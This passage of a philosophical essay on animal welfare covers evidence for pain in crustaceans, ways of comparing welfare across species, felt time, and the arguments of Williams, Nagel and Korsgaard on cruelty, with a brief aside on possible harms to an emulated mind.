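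In late 2026, the governments responsible for England and Wales say that boiling a lobster alive is unacceptable, relying on general rules about killing that don't mention boiling. A government's reading of those rules doesn't bind a court. If a cook were prosecuted, his lawyer could argue about whether the rules apply to him and whether the lobster's suffering was avoidable. The second argument would be difficult to win if the cook could have bought an electric stunner, and he couldn't credibly claim that nobody had raised the question.

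### What people still decide

The experiments reduce the role of imagination in judging an animal, but people still decide which options to offer. Hughes and Black's hens could choose chicken wire over steel, but they could not choose a dust bath because none was offered. Fraser and Matthews suggest looking at how a species or its wild ancestors live, since a sow's favourite place to give birth is probably much like the nest site she would find in a wood. A scientist can learn what sows look for in this way without feeling any wish to nest, but the approach helps less when an artificial building contains something no wild animal has met.

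People also rely on human concepts when they decide what counts as a sign of pain. Crook counted stripping the skin as a response to pain because the octopus did it at the site of the injury, and because it also avoided the chamber and sought relief. An animal whose pain worked differently might not do any of these things. Biologists have watched insects keep putting their full weight on crushed feet. The insects may feel nothing when they are injured, or they may feel something that doesn't make them keep weight off the foot, and we can't tell which by looking for guarding and limping.

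The eight criteria also come from what scientists know about pain in humans and other mammals. Scientists know that nociceptors, brain connections and painkillers matter to pain mainly from studying these animals, and they know it about humans because people can say when something hurts. But the criteria don't require a cortex, a backbone or facial expressions, and octopuses scored very high with a brain that evolved almost entirely separately from ours. This counts against the possible objection that the reviewers only measured how closely a crab resembles a mammal. The criteria would still tend to miss a creature that suffered in a thoroughly unfamiliar way, so they are better at supporting the claim that an animal feels pain than the claim that it doesn't.

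The best answer to the critic is that different tests can go wrong in different ways. Suppose someone thinks crabs are nine times as likely to feel nothing as to feel pain. Suppose also that an animal that feels pain is three times as likely to pass a certain test as one that doesn't. If crabs pass, the odds against their feeling pain fall from 9:1 to 3:1. If they pass three independent tests of the same strength, the odds shift by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, from 9:1 against pain to 3:1 in favour.

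This works only if the tests are independent, meaning that passing one doesn't make an unfeeling animal more likely to pass the others. If all three detect the same ability, they amount to one test, and the odds stay at 3 to 1 against. Some of the eight criteria overlap. An octopus has to be able to learn before it can come to prefer the chamber where it received lidocaine, so a very good learner without feelings might meet both of the last two criteria. An anaesthetic that stops nerves from firing will change how an animal responds to injury whether or not the animal feels anything. The anatomy of a crab's brain and its willingness to give up a good shell are quite different kinds of evidence, so it is less likely that both would be misleading.

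The figure of three is invented, and nobody can replace it with a measured one, because researchers would need a group of animals they knew to be unfeeling so they could count how many passed. The closest they have are cases like the headless cockroach that learns to lift its legs, which suggests that simple learning is only weak evidence of feeling.

Test results can also conflict, as they did with the hens. Few people think hens can't suffer, so the mixed results probably reflect the limits of the tests, or that an animal can be doing well in one respect and badly in another. It would be unfair to require more consistent results from tests on crabs. If a painkiller changed nothing in one species, that could be evidence that the species doesn't feel pain, but only if the drug is known to work on its nerves.

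Scientists have tested crabs more thoroughly than lobsters, so the guest who accuses the cook has to rely partly on evidence from crabs. This is fairly reasonable, because both animals are decapods, with the same general plan of nerves and many of the same ways of dealing with danger, and they are far more closely related to each other than to us. If true crabs feel pain, it would be surprising if lobsters didn't. An experiment that let injured lobsters choose between two tanks, one of which they had learned to associate with an anaesthetic, would be more convincing evidence than their relationship to crabs.

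## Comparing harms across minds that perceive differently

Suppose the experiments on crabs convince the cook that his lobster suffers in the pot. He can still say that a good dinner justifies a minute of mild discomfort. His guest thinks the suffering is out of proportion to the dinner, so she needs some idea of how bad the suffering is. A crab that gives up a good shell after a shock probably minds the shock, but she can't tell from its choice whether it minds as much as a dog or a person would.

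### Paddy and Sneezy

Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, explains the difficulty with two otters she used to work with, Paddy and Sneezy. Suppose a keeper gives each of them some yabbies, which are Australian crayfish, then measures how much they call and how far their heart rates change. She combines the results into one score. Paddy scores 200 and Sneezy scores 100. (The example leaves out the yabbies' point of view.)

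Paddy may be enjoying her yabbies twice as much. But Sneezy may be enjoying his just as much as she is, or more, and simply be a less excitable otter. In the simplest case, a score depends on two things:

score = strength of feeling × reactivity

Sneezy's score of 100 might come from a feeling of 100 and a reactivity of 1. Paddy's score of 200 might then come from a feeling of 200 and the same reactivity, or from a feeling of 100 and a reactivity of 2. The keeper knows only the scores and can't tell from them which explanation is right.

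Paddy might also hate yabbies, in which case her cries would express disgust. Browning sets this possibility aside because an animal that approached what it hated and avoided what it loved would be unlikely to survive. Evolution gives us less reason to expect two animals with equally strong feelings to react equally strongly. Even people with similar injuries differ in how much pain they can stand and how much of it they show.

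The keeper can work out where Paddy and Sneezy each are between that otter's own worst and best states, but she has no formula for converting one otter's scale into the other's, as there is for Celsius and Fahrenheit. She would have this problem even if she accepted that both otters have feelings.

### What the animals must have in common

The keeper can get an answer if she assumes that the otters are alike in one respect. Browning describes two such assumptions, using an example in which the keeper tests both otters in many situations and finds that Paddy's scores range from 15 to 350 and Sneezy's from 2 to 180.

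The first assumption is that the otters have the same capacity for welfare, so that Paddy's best and worst states feel as good and as bad as Sneezy's. The keeper can then put both otters on a scale from 0 to 1:

position = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

This gives (200 − 15) ÷ (350 − 15) for Paddy and (100 − 2) ÷ (180 − 2) for Sneezy, both about 0.55. On this assumption they like yabbies equally, and Paddy just shows a stronger reaction to everything.

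The second assumption is that the otters respond alike, so any given score reflects the same strength of feeling in both. On this assumption, Paddy enjoys her yabbies twice as much as Sneezy enjoys his, and her best moments are nearly twice as good.

If two animals gave similar scores in every situation, Browning thinks the keeper could make both assumptions, because otherwise differences in feeling and reactivity would have to cancel out every time, which would be a strange coincidence. Paddy and Sneezy belong to the same species, but their ranges are so different that at least one of the assumptions must be false for them.

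The keeper needs evidence to justify assuming the same capacity, either that the brain parts that produce good and bad feelings are alike or that they evolved to meet the same needs. This evidence is fairly good among mammals, whose brain structures for such feelings appear to be homologous. She needs evidence about the particular reaction she is measuring to justify assuming the same response. Mice urinate in a new place to mark it with their scent, whereas rats do so out of fear. Tethering lowers a stress hormone in bulls and raises it in pigs. Prey animals tend to keep quiet when in pain, because a cry would attract predators. Browning expects heart rate to be more comparable between animals than behaviour, because it depends less on what each animal has learned.

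Measuring several unrelated reactions would also help. If Paddy outscored Sneezy on all of them, the best explanation might be that she felt more. If she outscored him on only some, the difference would more likely lie in how the two otters react. This reasoning fails if a single brain signal drives all the reactions, because an unusually strong signal would then raise every score.

Welfare is hard to compare between very different animals. Browning imagines a zoo manager who can afford either a heated rock for a lion or new logs for ten lungfish. Lions and lungfish may differ greatly in how much they can feel, and scientists probably couldn't measure both by the same signs. If the manager imagined being each animal, she would mostly learn which item she would prefer herself. Browning concludes that nobody can yet meaningfully compare the lion's gain with the lungfish's.

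Counting desires instead of feelings doesn't avoid the problem. Kammerer proposes asking how badly an animal wants something, but a lion's strongest desire may be stronger than a lungfish's. To compare those desires, we would again have to assume that the two animals are alike in some way.

The guest and the cook don't always need a comparison between species. If she says he should have stunned the lobster before boiling it, she is comparing two ways for a lobster to die. Both of Browning's assumptions are most plausible for comparisons between lobsters, and the guest can say which death is worse without knowing how either compares with human pain. She needs a comparison between species only when the cook says the stunner costs too much, and then a rough one may do. Browning likewise says that, for decisions in general, a comparison has to be only as reliable as its purpose requires.

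### Estimating welfare ranges

Some choices do require numbers, such as a charity's choice between helping hens and helping shrimp on a fixed budget. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate each species' welfare range, the difference between the best and worst states its members can experience. Other things being equal, a harm that takes an animal halfway from neutral to its worst possible state is worse if that worst state is more intense.

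Gaffney, Lavery and colleagues (2023), in *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons*, set out a method:

1. Choose a theory of what makes an animal's life go well. They chose hedonism, on which only good and bad experiences count.
2. List measurable traits that might indicate how good or bad an animal's experiences can be. These are proxies, since nobody can measure the experiences directly. Experts then decide how much weight each proxy deserves, answering questionnaires in several rounds and seeing an anonymous summary of each other's answers in between.
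3. Search the scientific literature for evidence that each species has each trait, and rate how good the evidence is.
4. Combine everything in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs.

In each round of the simulation, a computer picks one expert at random and uses that expert's weights. For each proxy, it picks one study, favouring the more credible ones, and draws a value from it. It then calculates the weighted average of these values. At least 10,000 rounds produce a spread of results that reflects disagreement among both experts and studies. The researchers express each result as a fraction of the score of an imaginary reference species, which has the highest observed value for every proxy.

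The research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated welfare ranges for eleven farmed animals, with humans as the reference species, and published the results in *Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates* (Fischer, 2023). The team reviewed evidence on more than 90 traits. It reasoned that good and bad feelings probably evolved to help animals judge what matters, choose between options and learn, so it looked for signs of complex thinking, complex decisions and a rich emotional life. In the table, the human welfare range is 1, and the low and high estimates are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

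| Animal | Median | Low to high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Crayfish | 0.038 | 0 to 0.491 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Crabs | 0.023 | 0 to 0.414 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
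| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The estimates are very uncertain. The high figure for chickens is more than 400 times the low one, and the figures for octopuses range from almost nothing to well above the human range. Rethink Priorities calls the estimates placeholders but considers them the best available.

Lobsters aren't in the table, so the guest would have to use the figures for crayfish. Suppose the boiling water puts the lobster in its worst possible state for one minute, and that a shorter experience can be just as bad as a longer one if it is proportionally more intense. At the median estimate of 0.038, that minute would be as bad as about two seconds in the worst human state on the same scale. At the high estimate it would be as bad as 29 seconds, and at the low estimate it wouldn't be bad at all.

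The guest has reason to think two seconds is too low, because the team had already reduced its figures to allow for the chance that an animal feels nothing. The 0.038 for crayfish therefore reflects both how likely they are to feel and how much they would feel. A charity may want a figure like that when it divides its money. But if the cook has already agreed that lobsters suffer, he can't also discount their suffering for the chance that they feel nothing.

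### The choices behind the figures

The figures also depend on how researchers fill gaps in the evidence. Gaffney and colleagues give the example of a species that scores 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on three proxies, while nobody has studied a fourth. If the researchers ignore the gap, the average is 0.3. If they copy the missing value from the species they are comparing it with, and that value is 0.9, the average is 0.45. If they count the gap as zero, the average is 0.225. The highest average is twice the lowest, although the evidence about the species is the same in all three cases.

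Rethink Priorities treated missing evidence as a reason to lower its estimates. Its *Welfare Range Table* reports many unknowns, especially for invertebrates, and many of the least studied traits are emotional ones. Carp and salmon score lower than pigs and chickens, but the team suspects this is largely because scientists have studied fish less.

The team also had to decide which models to use. It left out one that treated species as equal, because critics might have accused the team of favouring animals. It recorded most traits as present or absent, though many come in degrees. Some of the results surprised the team. Fischer finds it implausible that bees have a larger welfare range than salmon, but he let the result stand because the team had no principled way to change it.

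Rethink Priorities says that someone who rejects hedonism might cut the animals' figures by about two thirds, but not by much more, because good and bad experiences also matter a great deal on most other theories. The team also assumes that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them, which is a moral assumption that empirical research can't confirm.

Proxies that suit people may not suit an octopus. Gaffney and colleagues discuss emotional contagion, in which one animal catches another's mood. This may be a reasonable sign of feeling in animals that live in groups, but octopuses live largely alone and may have had no use for such an ability. A low score on this measure would then reflect their way of life rather than weak feelings. The researchers also warn that people choose proxies with human welfare in mind and may miss whole categories that matter to other species.

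The most serious weakness concerns intensity. A welfare range is supposed to measure how intense an animal's best and worst experiences can be, but Gaffney and colleagues admit that intensity is extremely hard to compare between species. They suggest that experts can give any direct proxy for it a very low weight. The estimate then depends mostly on traits such as learning and decision-making, and it is unclear why a cleverer animal should feel a burn more strongly. Browning treats the use of such proxies as relying on a version of her assumption that animals respond alike, because researchers have to assume that equally complex animals have the same capacity for feeling, whatever their species.

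The size of a welfare range also doesn't determine how much of it lies below neutral. To convert harms to animals into human terms, Rethink Priorities assumes that the best and worst states are equally far from neutral. In its example, humans range from −50 to 50 and chickens from −5 to 5. Moving a hen from a conventional cage to a cage-free barn raises her from −2.5 to −1.25. This gain of 1.25 is 2.5 per cent of the distance from neutral to the best human state, so a year in the barn instead of the cage is worth 0.025 healthy years of human life.

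Now suppose that chickens can suffer much more than they can enjoy themselves, so their welfare ranges from −9 to 1. Their welfare range is still 10. But if the cage again makes the hen half as badly off as she could be, and the barn a quarter as badly off, moving her to the barn raises her welfare from −4.5 to −2.25. The gain is nearly twice as large as before.

The human end of the scale is doubtful too. Rethink Priorities defines the best human state as the average welfare of an average person in full health. If the worst state is equally far from neutral, it is only as bad as an ordinary healthy life is good. Most people would say being boiled alive is much worse than that. These figures may help a charity compare large programmes, but they are a poor measure of agony, which is what the guest and the cook disagree about.

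### Flicker and felt time

A minute in the pot might also feel longer or shorter to the lobster than it would to us. A fly that dodges every swat can seem to have plenty of time to react. If it experiences the world in something like slow motion, a brief injury might feel much longer to the fly.

The usual evidence for such differences comes from vision. A light that flashes fast enough looks steady. The rate at which it starts to look steady is called the critical flicker-fusion frequency, and for people it is about 60 hertz (flashes per second). Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?* reports measurements for more than 70 species, ranging from about 7 to about 200 hertz.

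The pied flycatcher, a small bird, has a rate of 146 hertz, and the leatherback turtle has a rate of 15. If felt time rises in proportion to this rate, we can compare a harm that lasts one minute for each of them:

felt length for the flycatcher, in turtle minutes = 1 minute × 146 ÷ 15 ≈ 9.7 minutes

In human terms, a minute would feel like about two minutes and 26 seconds to the bird and only 15 seconds to the turtle. The minute would therefore feel almost ten times as long to the bird, and hurting the bird for a minute would be nearly ten times as bad as hurting the turtle equally intensely for the same time.

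The flashing-light test is weak evidence of how long pain feels to an animal. It measures how quickly the animal's visual system can separate one flash from the next. A flycatcher has to catch insects in the air, so it would need quick eyes however time felt to it. A person's rate rises in brighter light, but brighter light doesn't make a toothache feel longer. People who have never been able to see have no such rate, but they still experience pain over time. Animals that seem very similar can also have very different rates.

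Even if faster vision usually went with slower felt time, the two might not change in proportion. Doubling the flicker rate could go with a tenth more felt time, or with ten times as much. Jason Schukraft, who studied the question for Rethink Priorities, estimated about a 40 per cent chance that flicker rates roughly track felt time, even under ideal conditions. The organisation still used the rates, discounted for this doubt, to adjust its welfare ranges, so the table already accounts for some uncertainty about eyesight.

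### Mogensen's doubts about felt time

Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and felt duration*, doubts that a better measure of felt time, if scientists find one, would show how bad a pain is. *Noûs* published a peer-reviewed version of the argument (Mogensen, 2025).

Some people are sure that, between two pains, they should choose the one that feels shorter, even if it lasts longer by the clock. Mogensen thinks they have no good reason to be so sure, because nobody has explained what felt duration is in a way that shows why it would matter. He doesn't claim to prove them wrong.

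The difference must be in the experience itself, not just in a belief about how much time has passed. If a pain lasts five minutes and the patient thinks it lasted six, her mistake doesn't make it any worse. Mogensen therefore looks at two theories of what the difference might be.

On the first theory, people sense how long something takes by comparing it with their own stream of conscious thoughts. If a man has more thoughts than usual while falling off a ladder, the fall seems long to him. Mogensen accepts that this may explain the feeling, but he doesn't see why a pain should be worse just because the person having it thinks faster. Frightening thoughts might make the pain worse, but then the harm comes from their content rather than their speed. The theory also fits lobsters badly, because a lobster may have no stream of thoughts to compare with the heat. If the hot water hurts, it presumably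 still hurts for as long as the lobster can feel it.

On the second theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer when it fills more of them. Suppose each frame contains a burst of pain lasting a hundredth of a second, with gaps between the bursts. An animal with 20 bursts a second is in pain for a fifth of each second, and one with 40 is in pain for two fifths. The second animal is worse off because it spends more time in pain *by the clock*, so Mogensen says this case doesn't show that felt time matters in itself. Someone could avoid his conclusion by claiming that the bursts take no time and can only be counted. Mogensen admits this is all very speculative, since nobody knows whether experience comes in frames.

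Mogensen answers an objection about computers in his summary of the argument, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*. Suppose a program simulates a person who really feels pain. If an engineer runs the program at half speed, the simulated person can't tell the difference, so many people conclude that the pain is equally bad at either speed.

Mogensen argues that one pain can be worse than another even when the sufferer can't tell them apart. For example, one steady pain might last a second and another, equally intense, might last two. If we match each moment *t* of the first with moment 2*t* of the second, the pain feels exactly the same at both. In that sense nobody could tell the two pains apart, but the longer one is surely worse.

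A commenter on the summary replied that slowing a computer down lengthens only the pauses between its steps, not the steps themselves, and that a pause in which nobody feels anything adds no pain. If the commenter is right about how such a mind would work, the slower simulation may be no worse than the faster one. That wouldn't refute Mogensen, since the two would contain the same amount of pain by the clock, but it would remove his reason for treating pain in a slower simulation as longer.

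Schukraft saw no reason to treat the duration of an experience differently from its intensity. When two people get the same electric shock and one feels it more, we care about how strongly each of them feels it, not about the strength of the current. Mogensen replies that the strength of the current should be compared to how long the stimulus lasts, not to how long the feeling lasts. If someone touches a hot stove, we care about how long the burning feeling lasts afterwards, not how long her hand was on the metal, and we can time that feeling with an ordinary clock.

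Schukraft put the chance that species differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally at about 70 per cent. Mogensen suggests 10 to 30 per cent, though he doesn't hold this view very firmly. He accepts that the rate of experience may well vary, and that a different rate might also make a pain more intense, which would matter. For now, the guest does best to measure pain in clock time, as the judges in *Ford v. Wiley* did when they counted the oxen's pain in weeks without asking how long a week feels to an ox. If a week does feel longer to some animals than to us, her estimate of their pain will be too low.

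### Alien harms

All these comparisons start from a harm that somebody has already noticed. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) ask about harms that go unnoticed because nobody can imagine them.

Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, a computer copy of a human brain based on scans of thousands of people. The company that makes her trains her to be safe and useful, over what would be millions of years of her experience. Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which the company may wrong her, including making her suffer, deceiving her, erasing copies of her and controlling what she believes. They argue that even if the company could justify all ten, it would still have to show that it wasn't wronging her in some other way.

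They think this would be especially hard because Emma may be vulnerable to *alien harms*, which they define as harms we can neither undergo nor imagine undergoing. They get the idea from Nagel's bat. We can make sense of a bat having sensory experiences radically unlike ours, so we can also make sense of a creature suffering in ways we can't. Emma started from human brains, but her training was so strange that people may no longer be able to imagine her experience either. She may also be immune to some harms that would hurt us.

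Strange perceptions are only a reason to think that strange suffering is *possible*. A sense foreign to us can still cause a familiar kind of pain, as when ultrasound hurts a bat's ears. Bradley and Saad need a case in which the suffering itself is foreign, as might be true of something a bat feels through echolocation. Nobody has shown that bats suffer like this. But if such suffering exists, people would leave it off a list of known harms, so a list that looks complete to us is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

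Showing that a treatment is not cruel is harder than showing that it is. A critic can show that a bat suffers in its cage by finding one serious harm, but to show that it doesn't, the keeper would have to rule out every kind of harm, including kinds she has no concept of. If she checks for pain, hunger, fear, heat and noise and finds nothing wrong, she still hasn't shown that the bat is unharmed. If bats have a kind of suffering that people have never thought of, her inspection would miss it.

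She can find signs of a harm without being able to name it, though, since the bat may keep leaving a room that is bad for it. This kind of evidence would be much weaker for Emma. The company keeps changing her until she stops behaving in ways it doesn't want, and Bradley and Saad point out that it has more reason to prevent the *appearance* of suffering than the suffering itself. If Emma never tried to leave a room, her makers might have trained her not to.

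The mere possibility of alien harm can't make the keeper cruel, because then every keeper would be. It doesn't help her decide what to do either, because any change to the cage might cause an unimaginable harm as easily as prevent one. Bradley and Saad mention that there may be alien benefits too. She has a better reason to worry where the bat's life differs most from the one its senses evolved for, such as in a small room full of machines. If she has never compared the two lives, or never given the bat a way out, she has little reason to be confident that she is treating it well.

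## Whose values decide what counts as cruel

Even if scientists found out exactly how much a caged bat suffers, its keeper could still say that calling the cage cruel only expresses a human standard. He could point out that owls eat bats without remorse and that the rest of the universe is indifferent. His objection would be to human values, not to the limits of human imagination or concepts, so no further fact about bats would answer it.

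He might mean that humans make the judgement, that human values determine whether it is true, or that it protects only interests that resemble human ones. He needs a separate argument for each of these claims.

Humans judge what counts as cruel, as far as anyone knows, but it doesn't follow that their values make the judgement true. Only humans have measured the distance to the moon, and that distance doesn't depend on their measuring it. The keeper may reply that cruelty isn't like distance. He may be right, but to show it he has to say something about cruelty, not about who judges it. It also doesn't follow that humans protect only interests like their own, since a parliament made up entirely of men can vote for maternity leave.

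Even if human values did make judgements of cruelty true, an animal's interests wouldn't have to resemble ours to count, because people can value things they have no use for themselves. For example, people who care whether a bat can hunt by echo can call it cruel to stop the bat from doing so.

Philosophers have given very different accounts of what makes a judgement of cruelty true, and a hypothetical case helps to compare them. A bottlenose dolphin lives alone in a bare concrete pool. It eats well, the vet finds no illness or injury, and its owner says nobody has ever hurt it. Wild bottlenose dolphins usually live in groups. Each has its own whistle that the others recognise, and they find fish partly by echolocation. In the pool, no other dolphin answers its whistle, its keepers feed it dead fish, and its clicks echo off the same walls every day.

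### Williams's defence of the human prejudice

In his essay "The Human Prejudice", the British philosopher Bernard Williams defended giving people special concern because they are human. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, explains that Williams began by denying that anything is important from the point of view of the universe. Things are important only to someone. People who put humans first can therefore mean that humans matter more to us than dolphins do, without believing that humans matter more from the universe's point of view.

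Peter Singer and others call this preference for humans speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams thought the two work differently. When racists have to give reasons, they usually invent some, such as false claims about intelligence. Someone who pulls a stranger out of a river "because he's a human being" usually has no further reason and doesn't seem to need one.

Singer's side would rather base moral concern on an ability, such as the ability to suffer or reason. Williams asked why those abilities should count. If they count because they matter to us, then being human should count too, because it also matters to us. If they are supposed to be better than other properties in themselves, then his opponents must think the universe is on their side. According to *The Human Prejudice*, the University of Oregon's announcement of a lecture he gave there, he thought his critics were the ones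 projecting human attitudes onto the universe.

The objection that no trait matters from a standpoint outside all creatures works better against reasoning than against suffering. It is hard to say why the ability to do algebra should matter from such a standpoint. But we can explain why suffering should count without appealing to one, because things are going badly for the creature that suffers, and a dolphin's misery matters to the dolphin whether or not it matters to anyone else.

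Another critic, Julian Savulescu, objected that being human is only a matter of having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed, which has no moral significance. He argued that we would hardly care if half the people we know turned out to be made of silicon. Grau replies that this is because we would still think of them as human beings. He reads Williams as talking about the everyday idea of a human being, which is much older than genetics.

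Williams also attacked the idea of an ideal observer, an imaginary judge who feels everyone's suffering equally and so can tell us impartially what would be best. He thought that anyone who took on all that suffering would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer answered in 2009 that this would be true only of an observer who cared about nothing but suffering. His own view also counts pleasures, and only an extreme pessimist would think that they never make up for the pain. Grau doubts that pleasures would much comfort someone who was feeling every agony in the world at once. Grau may be right, but a judge can compare two injuries fairly even if living through every injury that came before her court would drive her mad.

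Williams thought that people are already disposed to extend their sympathies to other animals, and that they need no authority from outside human life to act on this disposition. He did not offer his view as an excuse for hurting animals, and it allows us to call the dolphin's pool cruel. To support the charge, we need to know how the dolphin is faring and show the owner that concerns he already has, perhaps for his dog, commit him to caring about the dolphin's welfare too.

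It is harder to know what to say to an owner who has no such concerns. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound reasoning from what already motivates him could lead him to do it. He described a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. Williams would call him brutal and selfish, but doubted that insisting he had a reason to be nicer to her added anything. On this view, a completely indifferent owner could be cruel to the dolphin and have no reason to stop.

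In "The Human Prejudice", Williams describes aliens who are wiser and better informed than we are, and who conclude that the world would be better without our prejudices, or without us. He thought that loyalty to our own species could justify resisting them, and he doubted that his opponents could justify resistance in any other way. Singer replied that we should reject tribal instincts and side with whoever is right, even in the far-fetched case where a fair-minded judge found that removing us was the only way to prevent much greater misery.

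Few people will find Singer's answer comfortable, but Williams's is uncomfortable too. If the aliens are just as loyal to their own kind and have no sympathy for ours, it is unclear what reason we could give them to let us out of our pool. In a 2019 review of a book on animals for The New York Review of Books, Nagel noted a related problem with basing morality only on people's interests and feelings. On that view, beings who had nothing to fear from us and felt nothing for us could enslave us or experiment on us without doing anything wrong.

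In the same review, Nagel doubted that partiality can justify much. Most people think it acceptable to favour their own families, and it may be acceptable to favour our own species too. But he thought this was far from allowing people to routinely sacrifice animals' lives for "the pleasures of the table". Watching a dolphin circle a pool is probably no more pleasurable than eating a good meal, so partiality can't do much to justify the owner's conduct either.

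### Nagel on why pain matters to everyone

Nagel argued in his 1979 Tanner Lectures on Human Values that some of our value judgements are true regardless of what we happen to value. His main example was pain.

Nagel distinguishes agent-relative reasons, which refer back to the person who has them, from agent-neutral reasons, which are reasons for anyone. If a holiday would be good for Jones, that may give only Jones a reason to want it. Everybody agrees that a person with a burn has a reason to want the pain to stop. Nagel asks whether other people have a reason to want it to stop too.

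Nagel imagines two people in hospital with severe burns after a fire. One says he understands why his own pain is a reason to give him a painkiller, and why his groaning neighbour's pain is a reason from the neighbour's point of view. But he can't see why the neighbour's pain should give *him* any reason to want the neighbour to have one. Nagel calls this crazy, because he thinks the neighbour's pain gives the man a reason by being just as awful as his own.

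Nagel argues that it would be very odd if pain gave only agent-relative reasons. I would have a reason to take an aspirin for my headache, but once I stepped back from my own point of view, there would be no reason for me to have one, and the relief I was pursuing would look worthless.

Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that someone in pain wants the pain to stop, and that this desire is about the pain, not about whose it is. The sufferer could still notice how bad the pain was after losing all sense of being one person among others. When we look at the pain from outside, we can therefore adopt the sufferer's attitude and think that the pain ought to stop, whoever is having it.

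This reasoning suits animals well. A dolphin in pain may have no idea of itself as one dolphin among many, but on Nagel's account its pain is still bad. Nagel drew this conclusion himself in a later book, *Mind and Cosmos*, where he treats it as simply true that if something I do will make another creature suffer, that counts against doing it. I can come to see this by generalising from how bad my own suffering is.

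Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, argues that Nagel hasn't justified this conclusion. Everyone's pain may be equally awful for the person who has it, but Nagel still has to show that its awfulness gives *other people* a reason to act. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard objects to how Nagel divides up reasons. She argues that values arise from relations between people, rather than being subjective or objective. On her view, my neighbour's groans give me a reason to act because he and I can make claims on each other.

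Nagel accepted that he had no proof. Someone can deny that pain is bad for anyone but its owner without contradicting himself. But Nagel thought that such a person has to explain why something horrible to everyone who feels it shouldn't count as bad, and that no good explanation is available. He also didn't take widespread disagreement about ethics as good evidence that there is no truth to be found. When people have a lot to gain from one answer, he said, we should expect them to disagree even if there is a truth. The owner of a dolphin park, for example, has a financial interest in concluding that keeping dolphins captive isn't cruel.

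Carlson is right that Nagel's argument has a gap, but the patient in the next bed doesn't have to resolve it by logic alone. He has to decide whether it is easier to believe that his neighbour's burns are bad, or that they are bad only for his neighbour. Most people find the first much easier to believe, and those who don't are unlikely to be persuaded by anything else Nagel says.

If being alone in the pool feels bad to the dolphin, then on Nagel's view everyone has a reason to want it to end, including paying visitors. They don't need to have had the feeling themselves. Nagel remarks that we would never know exactly how scrambled eggs taste to a cockroach, even with a very complete account of its sense of taste, but he thinks we can still understand such experiences in general terms. Visitors do need evidence that the dolphin feels bad, though, and a vet's finding that it is healthy doesn't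 settle whether it does.

Nagel's argument covers only simple pleasures and pains, the kind we want or want to avoid without having to decide. He says people's projects are different. He can't see the point of wanting to run twenty-six miles without stopping, and he doesn't think everyone has a reason to help people who want to. He suspects that species differ more in their values and ways of life than in their sensations, and he thinks any account of value has to admit that there are some values outsiders can't understand. Exploring a coastline by sound may be worth a great deal to a dolphin in a way we can't grasp. If a dolphin kept in a pool didn't feel bad about missing it, Nagel's argument about pain wouldn't show that anything was wrong.

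### Good for whom?

*Précis of fellow creatures* (Korsgaard, 2022) summarises Korsgaard's *Fellow Creatures* (2018), the book that Nagel reviewed. She says that value is always "tethered", meaning that whatever is good must be good *for* someone and whatever is important must be important *to* someone. If a person says that humans are more important than dolphins, she asks to whom. Humans may be more important to humans, but the dolphin's life is more important to the dolphin. On her view, there is no standpoint from which to rank them.

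Up to this point she sounds like Williams, who also denied that the universe keeps a ranking. He concluded that we may go on giving humans special weight. She concludes that we have to treat every animal as an end, a creature whose good matters for its own sake. Her argument, which adapts Immanuel Kant's, goes roughly like this:

1. When a person pursues something because it is good for her, she treats it as worth pursuing, and she expects others to respect that.
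2. Many of the things she treats this way, such as food, comfort and freedom from pain and fear, are good for her as an animal, not as a creature that can reason.
3. So she values her own good because she is a creature for whom things can be good or bad.
4. Other animals are such creatures too.
5. So she has to treat their good as worth respecting as well.

Kant thought we have no duties to animals, because they can't take part in making moral laws. Korsgaard replies that only rational beings can make the laws, but the laws can protect other beings too. Nagel, in The New York Review of Books, found this correction completely convincing.

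A critic can more easily resist the first step, since someone might pursue her own comfort without supposing that anyone else has a reason to care about it. In *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures* (2021), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith likewise objects mainly to the basic moves that Korsgaard takes from Kant, rather than to her extending them to animals. However, the critic may find it awkward to complain when somebody treads on her foot, because if she thinks that person had a reason not to, she has accepted the first step.

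Korsgaard takes her account of what is good for an animal from Aristotle. An organism functions well when it can do what keeps it and its kind alive. Plants function too, but animals are conscious and go after what is good for them. The good for an animal is therefore to live and function well as the kind of creature it is. Korsgaard regards pleasure as only part of that good, and also as a way of perceiving what is good.

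By Korsgaard's standard, a dolphin functions by acting and perceiving, not only by staying alive. The owner therefore can't show that his dolphin functions perfectly by pointing out that its heart is strong or that it may outlive its wild relatives. In the pool, it can't breed or live with others, and it has little use for its sonar. Korsgaard also holds that feeling pleasure on the right occasions is essential to functioning well, and the pool offers few such occasions. To call the pool bad for the dolphin, she needs to know how dolphins live and that they are conscious. She doesn't have to show that this dolphin is in distress, though distress would be good evidence that something is wrong.

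She argues that music and science have no value for animals that can't appreciate them, so those animals' lives are no worse without them. It also follows that we can infer little about what suits a dolphin from what suits us. A person might enjoy a quiet swim in an empty pool, but the quiet and emptiness may be bad for an animal that navigates and maintains its friendships by sound.

In *Animal Selves and the Good*, Korsgaard suggests that some things may be both better and worse for animals with more unified selves, whose experiences are more closely connected over time. Years of isolation could therefore be worse for a dolphin than for a carp, even if the dolphin is no more important. This comes closer to ranking animals than she might like, since in practice people would often help the dolphin first. But it ranks harms by how bad they are for the animals that suffer them, which fits her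 claim that all value is value for someone.

### The dolphin's own way of life

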